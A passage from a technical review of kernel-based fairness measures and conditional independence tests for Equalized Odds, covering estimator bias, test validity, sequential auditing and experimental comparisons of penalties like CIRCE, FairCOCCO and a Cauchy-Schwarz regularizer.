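$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}+\frac{1}{M^{(\beta-1)/(2(\beta+p))}} .$$

The batch term comes from the choice of people in the batch. Replacing one person changes the estimate by an amount of order 1/B, and the combined effect of B independent people is of order 1/√B. The constants in the proof are large, so with Gaussian kernels and a batch of 1,024, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.3 of its average with 95% probability. The earlier loan model with gaps of 20 and 10 points had a CIRCE of 0.0013, so this bound is too loose to estimate the size of the error, although the theorem is still useful for the rate.

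The holdout term comes from the regression. The number β, between 1 and 2, measures how smoothly the average features of A vary with Y. The number p, between 0 and 1, is smaller when a few features of Y contain most of its variance. If the kernel is Gaussian and Y is spread evenly over a bounded range, p can be arbitrarily close to zero.

| β | p | Holdout term | Increase in M needed to halve it |
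|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | close to 0 | 1/M^(1/4) | 16 times |
| 2 | 1 | 1/M^(1/6) | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/M^(1/8) | 256 times |

As β approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow. The best case, 1/M^(1/4), is also the best rate any method can guarantee for this kind of regression. The theorem assumes that the true relationship between Y and the average features of A belongs to the space of functions the regression searches.

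The two errors also affect training differently. Batch noise changes with every batch, so much of it averages out over many gradient steps. The holdout error stays the same throughout training, so it pushes the model in the same direction at every step. In one of the 2022 image experiments, the holdout set had 5,898 images and the training set 589,824. Making the holdout set a hundred times larger, about the size of the training set, would reduce the regression error only by a factor of about three at the best-case rate.

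### How regression error creates apparent dependence

Errors in the regressions can make a fair model look unfair. Let Y be a standard normal outcome, and let A and Ŷ each equal Y plus independent noise. Equalized Odds holds because only the noise remains once Y is known. But if ridge shrinkage makes both regressions estimate a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, each residual still contains 0.1Y.

With linear kernels on Ŷ and A and a constant kernel on Y, KCI averages the product of the two residuals, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. CIRCE averages the product of Ŷ and the residual of A, which gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Both averages should be zero. After squaring, CIRCE's false signal is 100 times as large as KCI's for any kernel on Y.

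The general formula has the same structure. Let b_Ŷ(Y) and b_A(Y) be the errors in the two estimated conditional mean embeddings, and let Y′ be an independent copy of Y. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, in their work on practical kernel tests, show that KCI's value for a fair model is

$$\mathbb E_{Y,Y'}\Big[k_Y(Y,Y')\,\langle b_{\hat Y}(Y),b_{\hat Y}(Y')\rangle\,\langle b_A(Y),b_A(Y')\rangle\Big].$$

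The errors usually vary smoothly with Y, so people with similar outcomes have similar errors. Both inner products then tend to be positive wherever k_Y is large, which looks like dependence. In CIRCE, the full embedding μ_{Ŷ|Y} replaces b_Ŷ. That embedding doesn't shrink as the data grow, so CIRCE relies entirely on an accurate regression for A.

In training, this error penalises accuracy. If the prediction in the example is sY plus noise, CIRCE's average becomes 0.1s, and the model can lower the penalty by shrinking s, which makes its predictions follow the true outcome less closely. HSIC penalises the perfect predictor in the same way, but more strongly. Centring the predictions doesn't help, because it removes their overall average but not their variation with Y.

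### Why no test works for every distribution

A significance test of Equalized Odds starts from the null hypothesis that the model is fair and rejects it if the measured dependence exceeds a threshold. A test at the 5% level should reject a fair model at most 5% of the time. Its power is the probability that it rejects an unfair one.

In the paper that introduced the generalised covariance measure, Shah and Peters proved that limiting false positives conflicts with detecting violations of conditional independence when all the variables are continuous. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below α for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, its power is at most α for every continuous distribution that violates it, whatever the sample size. With α = 0.05, such a test detects unfairness no more often than one that ignores the data and rejects at random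 5% of the time.

The proof depends on information hidden in the conditioning variable. He and colleagues illustrate this with a normal variable Y. Let Ŷ and A each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus independent standard normal noise. The correlation between Ŷ and A is about 0.89. Y explains this correlation, because knowing Y exactly reveals the digit and leaves only the independent noise, but no ordinary analysis would find this.

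The same idea can make any unfair model appear fair. Suppose we replace the distant decimal places of each person's outcome Y with digits that encode that person's A. The outcomes barely change, but Y now determines A, so Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given Y. A test that cannot distinguish the altered data from the original must reject both equally often, so if it rarely rejects the altered data, which are fair, it also rarely rejects the original.

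None of this applies to a categorical outcome. A bank that records only repayment or default can repeatedly shuffle A among people with the same outcome, recompute the measure each time, and see how unusual the original value is. This test controls the false positive rate at any sample size.

He and colleagues also show that, for KCI, the whole difficulty lies in estimating the conditional mean embeddings. If these are known exactly, a test that rejects when KCI exceeds

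$$32\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n-1}}$$

is valid for every sample size n and eventually detects any violation. The formula assumes kernels with values of at most 1. It is extremely cautious: at α = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.01 only with about 31 million people. Knowing the distribution of A given Y is enough if the test uses CIRCE instead.

The theorem has little bearing on training. A penalty needs a gradient that moves the model towards Equalized Odds, and an error that is the same for every model does not change the gradient. The harmful errors are those that vary with the predictions, as in the example where CIRCE favoured a less accurate model.

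The theorem is a serious obstacle for a regulator who wants to certify that a model is fair. With a continuous outcome, a rejection is evidence of unfairness only under a smoothness assumption. A failure to reject is even weaker evidence of fairness, because the test may lack power. A certificate would need an upper limit on the violation, and a useful limit also requires assumptions, because a sample can fail to reveal a disparity. For example, if a disparity changes sign between very narrow income bands in an unknown pattern, a sample with one person per band looks the same as a sample with no disparity.

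### Why KCI fails in practice

KCI often rejects models that are fair, even though few real datasets have information hidden in the thirtieth decimal place. In December 2025, He and colleagues traced these false rejections to ordinary regression error and to the kernel on Y.

The threshold for a KCI test can be estimated with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each person's contribution by a random sign, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the recomputed statistics exceed. The random signs remove any consistent pattern in the products of residuals, including one caused by regression error. The original statistic still includes that pattern, so regression error makes the threshold too low.

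More test data can make false rejections more likely. With exact regressions and a fair model, the statistic and the threshold both shrink like 1/n, where n is the number of people in the test. With a fixed regression error, the threshold still shrinks like 1/n but the statistic settles at a positive value, so a large enough test will reject a fair model almost every time. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap is valid in large samples if the regression data grow fast enough with n. Even in the best case, this means faster than n², so doubling the test sample requires more than four times as much regression data.

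He and colleagues studied the kernel on Y by simulating their sin(βY) example, where β sets how quickly the dependence changes sign as Y varies. The two variables are cos(Y) and exp(Y), each with added mean-zero noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two noise terms are independent in the fair version. Each test used 200 people, linear kernels on the two variables, and a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

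The false positive rate rose sharply over a range of bandwidths for k_Y when the regressions used 200 people, but stayed under control at every bandwidth when they used 1,000. Power depended strongly on the bandwidth in both cases, and the best bandwidth varied with β. At β = 3, the generalised covariance measure kept false positives low but failed to detect the dependence, because the positive and negative correlations cancel. KCI with the usual kernel also missed most violations, but it detected most of them when He and colleagues chose the kernel for its signal-to-noise ratio on separate data.

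If the regressions are poor, choosing the kernel that gives the strongest signal may select the one that best detects regression error. Using separate data to choose the kernel and run the test does not solve this problem, because both steps use the same inaccurate regressions.

In a further experiment, Y had three coordinates. The experiment used 200 people for the regressions and 200 for the test, with Gaussian kernels and β = 2. The two averages and the dependence all varied with the same coordinate in one version, and each varied with a different coordinate in the other.

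| What the averages and the dependence vary with | False positive rate | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same coordinate | 21% | 0% |
| Separate coordinates | 10% | 8% |

These rates come from 100 runs, so the false positive rates have standard errors of about 4 and 3 percentage points. The first version has more false positives because both regression errors follow the same coordinate and are therefore correlated. The correlated errors add to the apparent dependence, which also helps explain why the test missed no violations in that version.

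He and colleagues found the same sensitivity in photographs of faces. They tested whether the full image helps predict someone's age once a version with one region masked is known, using a neural network that predicts age from the masked image. Earlier researchers had used a network already trained on a large image collection and found p-values above 5%, which suggests that the hidden region isn't essential. He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, which made its predictions less accurate, and the p-values fell for every region. An auditor who used the weaker network would be more likely to conclude from the same photographs that a region matters.

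Two choices reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. He and colleagues recommend a centred version of the statistic, which averages out some of the regression error. They also note that a Gamma distribution gives a more conservative threshold than the wild bootstrap, so the test misses more violations.

### Splitting the data to reduce bias

SplitKCI, a test by Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), reduces KCI's bias in three ways. One is to fit the regression of Ŷ on Y twice, each time on half of the data. The test compares one person's residual from the first regression with another person's residual from the second.

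The regression error has a systematic part, such as ridge shrinkage, and a random part that depends on which people are in the sample. Ordinary KCI squares the error, so the random part adds a positive amount on average. SplitKCI avoids this by multiplying the errors of two independent regressions, because the product of their random parts averages zero. Each regression uses half the data but is only slightly less accurate, since accuracy improves slowly with sample size. In the proof, the bound on KCI's bias is more than 2,500 times the bound on SplitKCI's, although the researchers say the constants are unlikely to be tight.

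They also improve the regression for A with extra records that contain only A and Y. This is useful for fairness because a bank can use such records without having the model's predictions for those people. The third change allows simpler kernels in the regression of Ŷ on Y. A simple kernel may leave some of the dependence on Y in the residuals, but its regression can converge faster. The test can still detect every kind of violation in large samples as long as the regression for A is consistent.

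In one simulation, Y was a point on a circle, and A and Ŷ were noisy copies of it. The test sample had 100 points, and the regression for Ŷ used another 100. As the regression data for A grew from 100 to 1,000 points, SplitKCI approached the intended 5% false positive rate fastest, and KCI controlled it poorly. CIRCE reached 5% only with 1,000 points, where it missed about 90% of violations, while KCI and SplitKCI missed almost none. CIRCE misses so many because it doesn't remove any of the variation that Ŷ shares with Y, which obscures the much smaller variation that reveals the dependence.

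SplitKCI does not always reach the target false positive rate of 5%. In a second simulation, with non-linear dependence, it had fewer false positives than KCI but reached the target only when the regression data for both variables grew. The generalised covariance measure had few false positives in that simulation but almost never detected the dependence. With a 40-dimensional conditioning variable and 200 test points, none of the methods reached 5%, though the kernel tests did far better than the others.

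KCI and SplitKCI were also applied to the car insurance quotes that Ritov and colleagues had analysed, this time with data from four states. A fair version of the data was created by grouping neighbourhoods into 20 clusters by risk and shuffling the premiums within each cluster. On this version, both tests rejected conditional independence between premiums and minority neighbourhoods at about the intended 5% rate. On the original data, they rejected it in all four states.

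### A sequential test

An auditor who checks a model every month and stops at the first significant result will flag too many fair models as unfair. Ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, each using all the data so far, give a false positive rate of about 19%. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, adapt KCI into a test that allows the auditor to stop at any time.

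The test works like a series of bets against fairness. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new batch of data, chooses a fraction λ_t of it to bet. If the payoff is V_t, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}(1+\lambda_tV_t).$$

If the model is fair and the average payoff is at most zero, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore reject fairness as soon as the wealth reaches 20. With λ_t = 0.5 and a payoff of 1 per batch, this takes eight batches.

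The payoff compares the residuals of the new batch with those of earlier people and divides the result by the average dependence in the earlier data. Without this division, a weak but real dependence would produce tiny payoffs, and the wealth would grow very slowly. To protect against false positives, the test subtracts a small amount from each payoff and cuts off losses at −1 so that the wealth cannot become negative. After each batch, the auditor adds the data to the history and updates the regressions, the kernel on Y and the size of the bet.

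Exact control of false positives requires the true conditional mean embeddings and the exact distribution of the payoffs. With estimates, the average payoff for a fair model may be slightly positive. If U_t is an upper limit on that average, the false positive rate over T batches is at most

$$\alpha\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda_tU_t\Big).$$

The formula He and Sutherland derive for U_t includes the product of the two regression errors, terms that shrink as the batch grows, and a term containing 1/ε², where ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. With residual features of length at most 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of 20, the term containing 1/ε² alone is about 3.6. Betting 10% of the wealth each time would then push the bound above 1 within nine batches. The evidence that the test works in practice therefore comes mostly from experiments.

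Those experiments used batches of 20 and compared the test with three other sequential methods, which require a known or estimated distribution of one variable given Y. All the methods controlled false positives when that distribution was known exactly, but some did not when it was estimated from the incoming data. On the three-coordinate data with separate coordinates, the other methods failed to detect the dependence, produced far too many false positives, or both. The new test detected the dependence with a reasonable false positive rate.

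On the car insurance data with shuffled premiums, two of the other methods rejected fairness almost every time. The third made few false rejections but had little power. The new test also made few false rejections, and its power matched or exceeded that of the others. However, these results are for whole states, and each state's result is a majority vote across its insurers, which can hide errors in the individual tests. If ten independent tests each had a 20% false positive rate, a majority would wrongly reject less than 1% of the time.

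The theorem of Shah and Peters extends to sequential testing. He and Sutherland cite a 2026 result showing that no sequential test can guarantee useful power against every violation, even if it must wait for a very large sample before stopping. They describe it as an open question whether a test could meet a weaker guarantee, in which the false positive rate eventually becomes correct for each fair distribution, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

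### Bandwidth and ridge

For a standard normal outcome, the median rule gives a bandwidth of σ ≈ 0.95. In the simulation where the dependence alternates quickly (β = 3), the population value of KCI at that bandwidth is about a quarter of its value at σ = 0.3. The rule adjusts the bandwidth to the spread of the outcomes but not to how quickly the disparity changes with them.

Choosing the ridge parameter involves a similar compromise. A large ridge leaves some of Y's influence in the residuals, while a small one lets the regression fit noise. In theory, the ridge should shrink as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on β and p. These are unknown for real data, so Pogodin and colleagues choose the ridge for CIRCE by leave-one-out error.

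Liu and colleagues fix FairCOCCO's ridge at ε = 10⁻⁴ and train with batches of 64, 128 or 256. The effect of these choices is easiest to see in the version for demographic parity, whose estimate is Tr[R_Ŷ R_A]. If A is shuffled at random among n people, the estimate averages exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(R_{\hat Y})\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_A)}{n-1}$$

instead of zero. Each trace counts roughly how many features of the variable exceed the ridge. For a standard normal variable with a median-rule bandwidth, this is about 9.

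| Batch size | Average estimate with no dependence, ε = 10⁻⁴ | With ε = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The version for Equalized Odds has the same bias, which is usually larger because the pair (A, Y) has more features. The bias also depends on the model. Predictions that take only a few distinct values have a smaller trace, so the penalty is lower for them even when they are no fairer. A larger ridge reduces the bias but makes the measure less sensitive to fine differences. The bias is much smaller for binary variables because their traces are close to 1.

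Liu and colleagues checked how the FairCOCCO score converges on real datasets as the batch size changes, and consider small batches adequate for their experiments. A bank can run a similar check on its own data by shuffling A among people with the same or similar outcomes and then computing the penalty. The result is roughly the penalty a fair model would have at that batch size.

### Computing cost

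The number of operations needed for an exact inverse grows with n³. For the 45,222 people in a common census dataset, one inversion takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations, and a single similarity matrix fills about 16 gigabytes of memory. An inversion for a batch of 128 takes about two million operations, which makes small batches attractive despite their bias.

Liu and colleagues also use a low-rank Cholesky decomposition to approximate the n × n similarity matrix by LLᵀ, where L has only r columns. The computation time then grows in proportion to r²n. With r = 100, the census data require about 450 million operations, roughly 200,000 times fewer than an exact inversion. The approximation works well when a few features contain most of the variation, as is usual for a Gaussian kernel on a single variable. A kernel on many attributes may need a much larger r.

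Random Fourier features, the other shortcut, approximate each similarity with an error of order 1/√D, where D is the number of random waves. With 512 waves, the error is about 0.04. For CIRCE, recomputing the holdout matrices for 512 new waves and 5,898 images takes about 19 billion multiplications, so recomputing them once every 100 batches adds only about 0.2 billion per batch.

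## Training with the penalties and what experiments found

Training with a kernel penalty differs from ordinary training only in the loss. Suppose a bank trains a neural network with CIRCE and has already run the regression of A on Y. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of, say, 256 past customers, with their features, outcomes and attributes.
2. Run the features through the network to get 256 predictions, and compute the average prediction loss.
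3. Compute the penalty D̂ from the same predictions and add λD̂ to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The prediction loss treats customers one at a time, while the penalty compares them in pairs. For HSIC and CIRCE, it is a sum of terms M_ij k(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) whose weights M_ij don't depend on the model. With a Gaussian kernel on the predictions, the penalty pushes prediction i in the direction

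$$\frac{2\lambda}{\sigma^2}\sum_j M_{ij}\,k(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,(\hat y_i-\hat y_j).$$

A positive weight pushes two predictions apart, and a negative weight pulls them together. For example, suppose two repayers in group 0 have scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and two in group 1 have scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If the residuals of A are −½ for group 0 and ½ for group 1, the weights are proportional to ¼ within a group and −¼ across groups. With σ = 1, the sum is about −0.10 for each member of group 0 and 0.10 for each member of group 1, so the penalty lowers the scores in group 0 and raises those in group 1 by nearly equal amounts.

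The bandwidth σ limits how far this force reaches. The force is strongest between two predictions that differ by σ and about 450 times weaker between two that differ by 4σ. With σ = 0.05, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would barely affect each other, so the penalty could reflect a large disparity but do almost nothing to reduce it.

### Choosing λ

λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for fairness, so the data alone cannot determine its best value. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each of several values of λ and measure both error and unfairness on validation data. The bank discards any model that has both higher error and more unfairness than another, and the remaining models form an accuracy-fairness curve. It picks one of these models and evaluates it once on test data.

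A 2022 example from Liu and colleagues uses logistic regression with the FairCOCCO penalty. As λ rose to 2, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 60.6%. One intermediate model had 70.4% accuracy and a 7-point gap in true positive rates, and another had 67.8% accuracy and a 3-point gap. Narrowing the gap from 7 points to 3 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing the last 3 lowered it by another 7.2, which is more than many banks would accept.

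They also tested each model for conditional independence. At λ = 2 the p-value was 0.90, which means that a fair model would show a measured dependence at least this large 90% of the time. They mistakenly interpret it as a 90% chance that the predictions satisfy Equalized Odds.

Quinzan and colleagues recommend searching for the largest λ that keeps the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit, which requires training fewer models than tracing a full curve. They suggest a binary search on a logarithmic scale, for example from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴. After six training runs, the ends of the remaining range differ by a factor of about 1.3. The method assumes that accuracy falls steadily as λ rises, so random variation between runs can lead to the wrong λ.

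The range of weights to search depends on the penalty. Liu and colleagues chose from 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, while *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* searched from 10⁻⁶ to 150. In one of its tests, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gap in positive predictions from 6.7 to 2.8 points. Comparing methods on one shared grid could therefore favour whichever penalty suits that grid.

### FairCOCCO with one binary attribute

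Liu and colleagues tested FairCOCCO on a two-layer neural network, averaging most results over ten runs. They compared it with the same network without a penalty, and with penalties based on maximal correlation and mutual information, two other measures of dependence. The table gives accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | FairCOCCO | Maximal correlation | Mutual information |
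|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 84%, 19 | 83%, 4 | 82%, 8 | 80%, 10 |
| German (credit risk), nationality | 74%, 11 | 74%, 2 | 73%, 7 | 71%, 9 |
| Drugs (heroin use), ethnicity | 80%, 6 | 80%, 2 | 80%, 1 | 79%, 4 |
| COMPAS (violent reoffending), race | 90%, 6 | 89%, 0 | 88%, 4 | 88%, 3 |

These gaps cover only people with Y = 1. A model with a gap of zero can still have very different false positive rates across groups, so the table tests only half of Equalized Odds.

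Liu and colleagues conclude that FairCOCCO was the fairest method on every dataset except Drugs, but their results for Adult contradict this. On Adult, the method from *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) had a gap of 1 point, with 81% accuracy.

The German results are too noisy to rank the methods. Across runs, the gap had a standard deviation of 35 points without a penalty and 9 points with FairCOCCO. The smaller nationality group has only 37 of the 1,000 people in the data, so a test set of 200 contains about seven of them.

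The COMPAS results have a different problem. Liu and colleagues predict violent reoffending, which the data record for only about 11% of defendants. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 89% of the time with no gap, and FairCOCCO has exactly those results.

Their three older baselines score between 69% and 73% on COMPAS, far below that trivial model, probably because they used a different label. Liu and colleagues allowed themselves to copy scores from earlier papers, many of which predict any reoffending within two years. Plain networks reach about 67% on that label in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. *FairALM* (2020), which also compares against the method of Donini and colleagues, describes the COMPAS task as predicting recidivism in general. The older baselines' scores are therefore weak evidence of how FairCOCCO compares with them.

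Several other datasets also have one very common outcome:

| Dataset | Same prediction for everyone | No penalty | FairCOCCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-Census (income) | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| COMPAS (violent reoffending) | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Credit Card (default) | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Adult (income) | 75% | 84% | 83% |

A constant prediction satisfies Equalized Odds, so a model could score well in the first three rows without learning anything useful. Small gaps remained on KDD-Census and Law School, so those models were not completely constant, but their accuracy is not enough to tell how close they were to constant. Adult is the most informative dataset because FairCOCCO's accuracy there is well above the trivial level.

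### FairCOCCO with several attributes

Liu and colleagues tested joint protection of several attributes on five datasets, using their FairCOCCO score to measure joint unfairness.

The task in Communities and Crime is to predict a community's crime rate, and the sensitive attributes are the percentages of residents from different ethnic groups. FairCOCCO lowered the joint score from 0.27 to 0.11, but squared error rose from 0.22 to 0.63. Crime rates in the public data range from 0 to 1, which makes an average squared error of 0.63 almost impossible, so the researchers presumably rescaled them to have a variance of 1. If so, the share of variance the model explains fell from 78% to 37%.

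That is a large loss of accuracy for a criterion that allows perfect prediction. The demographic parity version of FairCOCCO had a squared error of only 0.49 on the same data. The two models may have been trained with penalties of different strength, so this doesn't prove that Equalized Odds reduces accuracy more. But it raises the possibility that some of the lost accuracy comes from the penalty or its estimate rather than the criterion itself.

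On KDD-Census, with sex, race and age as attributes, the joint score fell from 0.18 to 0.02 while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. Predicting a low income for everyone would also give 94% accuracy, so the small drop is weak evidence of a better trade-off.

The rival penalties do worse on the joint score in both cases:

| Method | Communities and Crime: squared error, joint score | KDD-Census: accuracy, joint score |
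|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.22, 0.27 | 95%, 0.18 |
| FairCOCCO | 0.63, 0.11 | 94%, 0.02 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.66, 0.15 | 93%, 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.65, 0.20 | 88%, 0.15 |

This comparison favours FairCOCCO, because the joint score is a normalised version of the quantity FairCOCCO minimises in training. The competing methods also used a separate penalty for each attribute, because they had no joint version.

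As a more independent check, Liu and colleagues split each attribute at its median and measured gaps in true positive rates. On Communities and Crime, FairCOCCO's gaps for the Black, Asian and Hispanic population percentages were 7, 11 and 5 points, compared with 10, 11 and 8 for mutual information. FairCOCCO did at least as well on every attribute, but its advantage was smaller than the joint scores suggest.

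The estimator's bias in small batches may also have affected these results. Liu and colleagues found that the FairCOCCO score became stable only in batches of more than 256 people, larger than any they used in training.

### FairCOCCO on images and medical decisions

Liu and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hair and expression. They trained an image classifier to predict three of these labels, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

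| Label | Gap, no penalty | FairCOCCO | Maximal correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 43 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Wavy hair | 18 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Smiling | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Accuracy for wavy hair fell by 1 point with FairCOCCO, from 81% to 80%, compared with 7 points for mutual information. These results are stronger than those for COMPAS or KDD-Census, because the original gaps are large and the smallest improvements are not confined to rare labels. However, the attractiveness labels are human judgements, and applying Equalized Odds means treating them as the true outcome.

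Another experiment used intensive-care records to imitate doctors' decisions about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. FairCOCCO reduced the gap between men and women from 5 points to zero, and accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. Here it conditions on how the patient's condition changed afterwards, which partly depends on the treatment, so the result is hard to interpret as ordinary Equalized Odds. For example, if doctors gave women less effective treatment, women's outcomes would already reflect that.

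### Experiments with the other conditional penalties

Perez-Suay and colleagues tested their 2023 regression penalty on a range of real fairness problems. They report promising curves of performance against fairness compared with other leading methods. Their linear models also let a user see which features gain or lose weight as the penalty becomes stronger.

Quinzan and colleagues aimed for counterfactual invariance, so they tested HSCIC mainly on simulated data, where the causal model is known. They measured how much a prediction varies when the sensitive attribute is changed in that model. Predictions with a lower HSCIC varied less, including when the sensitive attribute had 10 or 50 dimensions. For suitable λ, their method had lower error and less variation than a method that removes the attribute's influence by regression.

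Their one fairness dataset was Adult, with gender and age as the attributes. Because the data are real, they had to estimate the causal model. As λ rose, the variation approached zero, while accuracy fell and then leveled off. Predicting a low income for everyone would produce a similar plateau, at about 75% accuracy. They don't report error-rate gaps, and their penalty doesn't condition on true income, so the experiment doesn't test Equalized Odds.

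Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and the generalised covariance measure on simulated data and two image tasks, but used no fairness data. In the simulations, the prediction had to not depend on one input at any fixed value of another. All three penalties achieved this in simple cases, with almost identical errors. When the input they conditioned on had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely, and the generalised covariance measure lost more accuracy than CIRCE for the same invariance.

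The image tasks are closer to Equalized Odds because they condition on the true outcome. In one, a network predicts a shape's vertical position Y. The shape's horizontal position A is related to Y in the training images but not in a second set of test images. A network that relies on A does well in training but badly on the second set.

The error on the second set is an indirect test of conditional independence. For any outcome,

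$$P(\hat Y\mid Y)=\sum_a P(\hat Y\mid A=a,Y)\,P(A=a\mid Y).$$

If Ŷ is independent of A given Y, the first factor is the same for every a. The distribution of predictions at each outcome then stays the same even if the relationship between A and Y changes.

CIRCE and the generalised covariance measure both did better than HSCIC when the relationship was linear. In a non-linear version, A was symmetric random noise and the image showed the shape at horizontal position Y + αA². CIRCE did best in this version, and HSCIC came second. The generalised covariance measure did poorly because it detects only linear dependence on A, and the covariance between A and the displayed position is αE[A³] = 0.

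The last task was to estimate camera angle from photographs of 28 people's faces without relying on the direction of the light. CIRCE had a small advantage over HSCIC, and the generalised covariance measure was numerically unstable. These experiments suggest that CIRCE is a good penalty for continuous outcomes, but they don't measure its effect on error rates in lending or hiring.

### Rival measures of dependence

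The maximal correlation between Ŷ and A is the largest correlation that any transformations of the two can produce:

$$\rho(\hat Y,A)=\sup_{f,g}\,\mathrm{Corr}\big(f(\hat Y),g(A)\big).$$

The maximal correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) use it in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*. They replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute, the mean square contingency, and estimate the necessary densities by smoothing the data. FairCOCCO's demographic parity penalty has the same population value as this bound. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the normalised operator V, while the maximal correlation is the largest singular value. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they estimate the bound. Liu and colleagues point out that density estimates work poorly in high dimensions,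 which makes the method of Mary and colleagues less suitable for many attributes at once.

*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) uses exponential Rényi mutual information, another name for the mean square contingency. It also lets the user list the outcomes at which predictions must be independent of A. Listing every outcome gives Equalized Odds, and listing only Y = 1 gives Equal Opportunity.

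Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, measure how much a prediction helps someone guess the attribute. For Equalized Odds, the quantity is

$$I(\hat Y;A\mid Y)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(A\mid\hat Y,Y)}{p(A\mid Y)}\right].$$

One can estimate the dependence between Ŷ and A given Y by training a classifier to predict A from Ŷ and Y, and comparing it with one that uses only Y. The first classifier needs updating as the model changes. The method also requires discrete attributes, so Liu and colleagues split continuous ones at the median when they tested it.

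Adversarial methods train a second model to detect the attribute's influence and train the main model to prevent that detection. The conditional fairness method of Xu and colleagues works this way and can enforce Equalized Odds. Training can be unstable because each model's best response changes as the other learns.

*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) gives each person an artificial attribute Ã, drawn from the distribution of A among people with the same outcome Y. Under Equalized Odds, (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same distribution. The method therefore trains an adversary to distinguish the real attributes from the artificial ones, and trains the model to prevent this. It handles continuous and multiple attributes, but it needs a good estimate of the distribution of A given Y.

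With product kernels, CIRCE is the squared MMD between the real and resampled data. Given Y, the artificial attribute is independent of Ŷ and its average feature vector is μ_{A|Y}, so the difference between the mean embeddings of the real and resampled triples is the CIRCE operator. Computing CIRCE requires neither the artificial attributes nor an adversary.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz comparison

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, from December 2025, compares two groups' predictions by the angle between their mean embeddings:

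$$D_{CS}=-2\log\frac{\langle\mu_0,\mu_1\rangle}{\|\mu_0\|\,\|\mu_1\|}.$$

MMD measures the distance between the same two embeddings, so it also depends on their lengths. The paper argues that the new Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is better partly because, for Gaussian distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. This is a weak argument, because the inequality guarantees a low Cauchy-Schwarz value when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is low, but not the reverse.

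None of the main penalties in the comparison conditions on Y, so in theory they all aim at demographic parity. The paper nevertheless reports gaps in true positive rates, which it calls equal opportunity gaps. These are the results for gender, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | No penalty | MMD | HSIC | Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8.4 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
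| ACS-I (income) | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| ACS-T (travel time) | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 11.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| CelebA (attractive) | 35.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

HSIC and MMD more than doubled the gap in both income datasets, which confirms that penalties for demographic parity can make Equalized Odds worse. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest gap in every row, and also for race on three of the four tabular datasets. On the fourth, ACS-T, the gap for race was 0.4 points with HSIC and 1.4 with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

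On CelebA, accuracy on the "attractive" label fell from 78% to 63% with the HSIC penalty and to 65% with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. Liu and colleagues found much smaller drops in accuracy, as one would expect from a penalty that conditions on Y, although their networks and image processing were different.

Further tests on Adult covered some of the rival measures:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in positive predictions |
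|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6% | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Post-processing of Hardt and colleagues | 80.3% | 2.1 | 5.8 |

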